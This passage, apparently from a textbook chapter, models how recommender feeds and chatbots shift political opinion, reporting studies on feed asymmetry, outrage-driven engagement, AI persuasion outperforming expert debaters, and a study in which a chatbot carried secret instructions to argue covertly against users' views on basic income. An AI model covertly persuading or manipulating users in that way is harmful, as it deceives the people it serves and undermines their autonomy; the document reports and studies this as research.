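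The linear models in earlier sections don't predict this asymmetry. If turning on a feed adds a fixed amount to someone's average stance, turning it off removes the same amount, and opinion should move equally far in each direction over the same period. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative political activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the same accounts as before, so the algorithm's earlier recommendations continued to influence what they saw.

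In control terms, the list of followed accounts is part of the plant. A recommender changes this list, and the changes remain after the recommender is switched off. Suppose a user's followed accounts have an average stance of 0 and the algorithm shows her posts averaging 0.2. If she gradually follows new accounts until her list also averages 0.2, switching to the chronological feed no longer changes the average stance she sees. Researchers who only switched the algorithm off would wrongly conclude that it had never influenced her.

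The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed in other ways. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that traits such as a desire for control might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

Their result is hard to turn into a ratio, because the ratio depends on which change in content counts as the input. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and of liberal posts by 1.0, a net change in average stance of 0.019. If the standard deviation of opinions is 0.4, the observed effect is 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.048. The ratio would then be about 2.5, which is impossible in the model, where an opinion can't move further than the stance does. After seven weeks with the algorithm,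 the share of posts from conservative accounts was also 9.0 percentage points higher among all the posts available from the accounts people followed. Using that change as the input gives a ratio of about 0.53.

The second figure is close to the worked case, but this is partly luck, since the figure depends on an assumed standard deviation and a small subsample. The first figure is more informative because it is impossible, which implies that average stance leaves out something important about the feed. The algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, and a post from an activist may influence people more than a news report with the same leaning.

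The effect also seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the conservative share of political posts in their feeds rose by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for Republicans and independents. If everyone gave the feed the same weight, Democrats should have moved more. Bounded confidence could explain the difference, and so could Democrats giving less weight to conservative posts. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

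### Does engagement mean agreement?

The distance and extremity rules assume that people engage with content on their own side. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one for 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each feed and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

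Political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Internal tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so for political content, engagement rose while approval fell.

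Anger doesn't necessarily mean disagreement, since a reader may enjoy an angry attack on the other side. The extremity rule describes that behaviour fairly well. But Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This feed contained fewer tweets from users' political opponents than the engagement-based feed did, and less hostility towards users' own side. So the engagement-based feed included opposing and hostile tweets that users would rather not have seen, which neither click rule can explain.

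In the single-user model, the reader at 0.30 clicks on 65% of supportive articles. If we change the model so that outrage raises her click rate on opposing articles to 70%, a feed that compares click rates will classify her as opposing the proposal. It will then show her mostly opposing articles and record this as a success.

A better rule would give separate weights to agreement and anger, and the weight on anger probably differs between places. In the United States, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents drew especially many comments and "angry" reactions. In Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022, *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* found that hostility to Russians became much more common in posts, but expressions of solidarity with Ukrainians drew more engagement. A click rule estimated in one country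 could therefore make a feed in another favor the wrong posts.

Milli and colleagues also asked how each political tweet affected people's feelings. Tweets from the engagement-based feed made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents. The 2020 Meta study measured general feelings between two weeks and three months after its experiment began and found no significant effect. The two findings are compatible if reactions to single posts fade, or if people experience a tweet as unpleasant without changing their general view of the other party.

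### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can address a person's particular objections, so its influence may differ greatly from a feed's. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In their experiments on opinions, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first of these experiments lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average change in agreement relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

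| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, while professional fundraisers persuaded people to give 7 pence more.

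The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

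Participants were assigned to persuaders at random, so the same kind of person gave more weight to a long reply than to a short one. This is a problem for models that treat susceptibility as a property of the person. A controller could increase its influence by making more claims without changing its stance, but most of the models don't include the number of claims as an input.

Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decay fits the Friedkin-Johnsen rule better than DeGroot's, under which part of the shift from a single message would be permanent. However, hearing other people's arguments in the meantime could also have reduced the effect.

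If the AI's effect had shrunk by the same percentage each month for ten months, the monthly loss would be about 17%. Another experiment suggests much faster decay at first. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Three weeks later, 60% of the effect remained, a rate of decay that would leave almost nothing after ten months. The topics and conversations differed, but if changes in opinion generally fade quickly and then slowly, a model with one fixed value of $\beta$ can't reproduce both results.

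### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested what a persuasive chatbot could do when people use it for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters who had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

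| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval, in points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on the overall index was barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys did not show it growing. One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. This was despite the researchers adding an economics story and suggested economic questions to everyone's home page after the first five weeks.

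The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the difference. After adjusting for the share of people who received an argument, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who did, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversations. Users with more opportunities for the topic to arise received more than twice as many arguments as those with fewer, but they were no more persuaded.

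A modeller has to separate how often an input arrives from how much it moves people when it does. Taking the weight from the open conversation and assuming that a chatbot could apply it every week would greatly overestimate the chatbot's power. The covert result is also a poor upper limit, because it underestimates a chatbot's effect on a user who asks it for political advice.

The experiment also gives some evidence about adaptation. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to continue using it, but they sent about as many messages as the control group during the study. People readily recognised the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, and it still had ten times the effect. So noticing an attempt at persuasion doesn't make people immune to it, at least within one conversation. Noticing may matter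 more over months, when people can stop using the chatbot.

Neither conversational study settles how influence depends on a person's initial distance from the message. Averaging models predict that people who start further away will move further. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over humans was larger among people who initially agreed less with the policy, although people who already agreed also had less room to move. Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people with stronger opposing views, but this result depended on how they analysed the data.

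### What a null result leaves open

A null result with a narrow confidence interval rules out a large effect of the tested change during the study period, but it doesn't show that the feed as a whole has no influence. For example, the slow reader at the start of this section would change little during a five-article experiment, and users who had already followed accounts that X recommended hardly responded when the algorithm was switched off.

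Large changes in a small group may also barely affect the average. If 2% of viewers moved by half the scale and the rest didn't move, the average would change by 0.01, below the smallest effect that the YouTube experiments could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and use of YouTube and found none, but they say they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group.

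Experiments that treat only some members of a network can also underestimate an effect, because the treated users talk to the others. In the example of Fay and Gus from the section on learning controllers, raising only Fay's items by 0.1 eventually moves her by 0.035 and Gus by 0.015, so an experiment that uses Gus as the control will report an effect of 0.020. If the platform makes the same change for both, each of them moves by 0.050. The experiment therefore misses more than half of the effect, however long it lasts and however precisely it measures opinions.

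Creators pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm changes what people post by rewarding some content more than others, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Switching a few thousand users to another feed doesn't change what creators gain from outrage, so both groups in such an experiment read posts that the algorithm has already shaped.

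Some null results are informative despite these gaps. The YouTube experiments are hard to reconcile with a theory that feeds radicalise most people within a few sessions. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues also count against the idea that the effects of brief covert arguments steadily build up, at least for two or three mentions over eight weeks. Anyone who still expects a large effect has to specify what these studies missed and how long the effect would take to appear.

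### An experiment on the whole loop

To measure how much feedback contributes, researchers would have to vary whether the input responds to people while keeping the input itself the same. Most of these experiments varied the content, the ranking or the persuader instead.

| Experiment | Length of treatment | What the assigned input responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first three studies | About 23 minutes | The last video the person watched |
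| Piccardi and colleagues | 10 days | The hostility of posts, whoever was reading |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 7 weeks | The user's behaviour, in the algorithmic feed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A single conversation | The person's replies |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | Openings in conversation and the person's original view |

A replay group would isolate the effect of the feedback. Some users would get a feed that learns from their clicks. Each of the others would get the exact sequence of articles that the feed chose for a random user in the first group. Both groups would see the same articles overall, but only the first group's articles would depend on the reader's own responses.

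The single-user model predicts that readers with learning feeds would end up more extreme, on average, than readers in the replay group. Suppose half the readers start at 0.6 and half at −0.6, with the weights from the worked case, and that every learning feed settles on its reader's own side. The readers with learning feeds end up at 0.75 and −0.75. In the replay group, half the readers get a sequence from someone on their own side and also end up 0.75 from neutral. The other half get a sequence from the opposite side and end up 0.15 from neutral. The average distance from neutral is therefore 0.75 with feedback and 0.45 without it. If a real experiment found no difference between the groups, the content might still have influenced people, but matching it to their clicks would have added little to how extreme they became.

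Researchers would need people who were new to the platform to avoid prior exposure. They would also have to assign whole groups of friends to the same kind of feed, so that conversations reinforced the effect instead of carrying it into the comparison group. Surveying opinions several times during the experiment, and several more times after everyone returned to a common feed, would help separate stubbornness from the weight people give to articles. To test whether that weight had changed, they could show everyone the same short message at the beginning and end and compare how far it moved them.

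Creators would respond only if the change affected much of their audience, so a test of the largest loop would have to cover a whole region or language community. It would also need many separate communities, because people in the same one don't provide independent evidence. Liu and colleagues thought their samples were already near the limit of what researchers could recruit for sessions of that length. A platform could assign whole communities much more easily, but outside researchers would then depend on it for access and for an accurate record of what its algorithm did.
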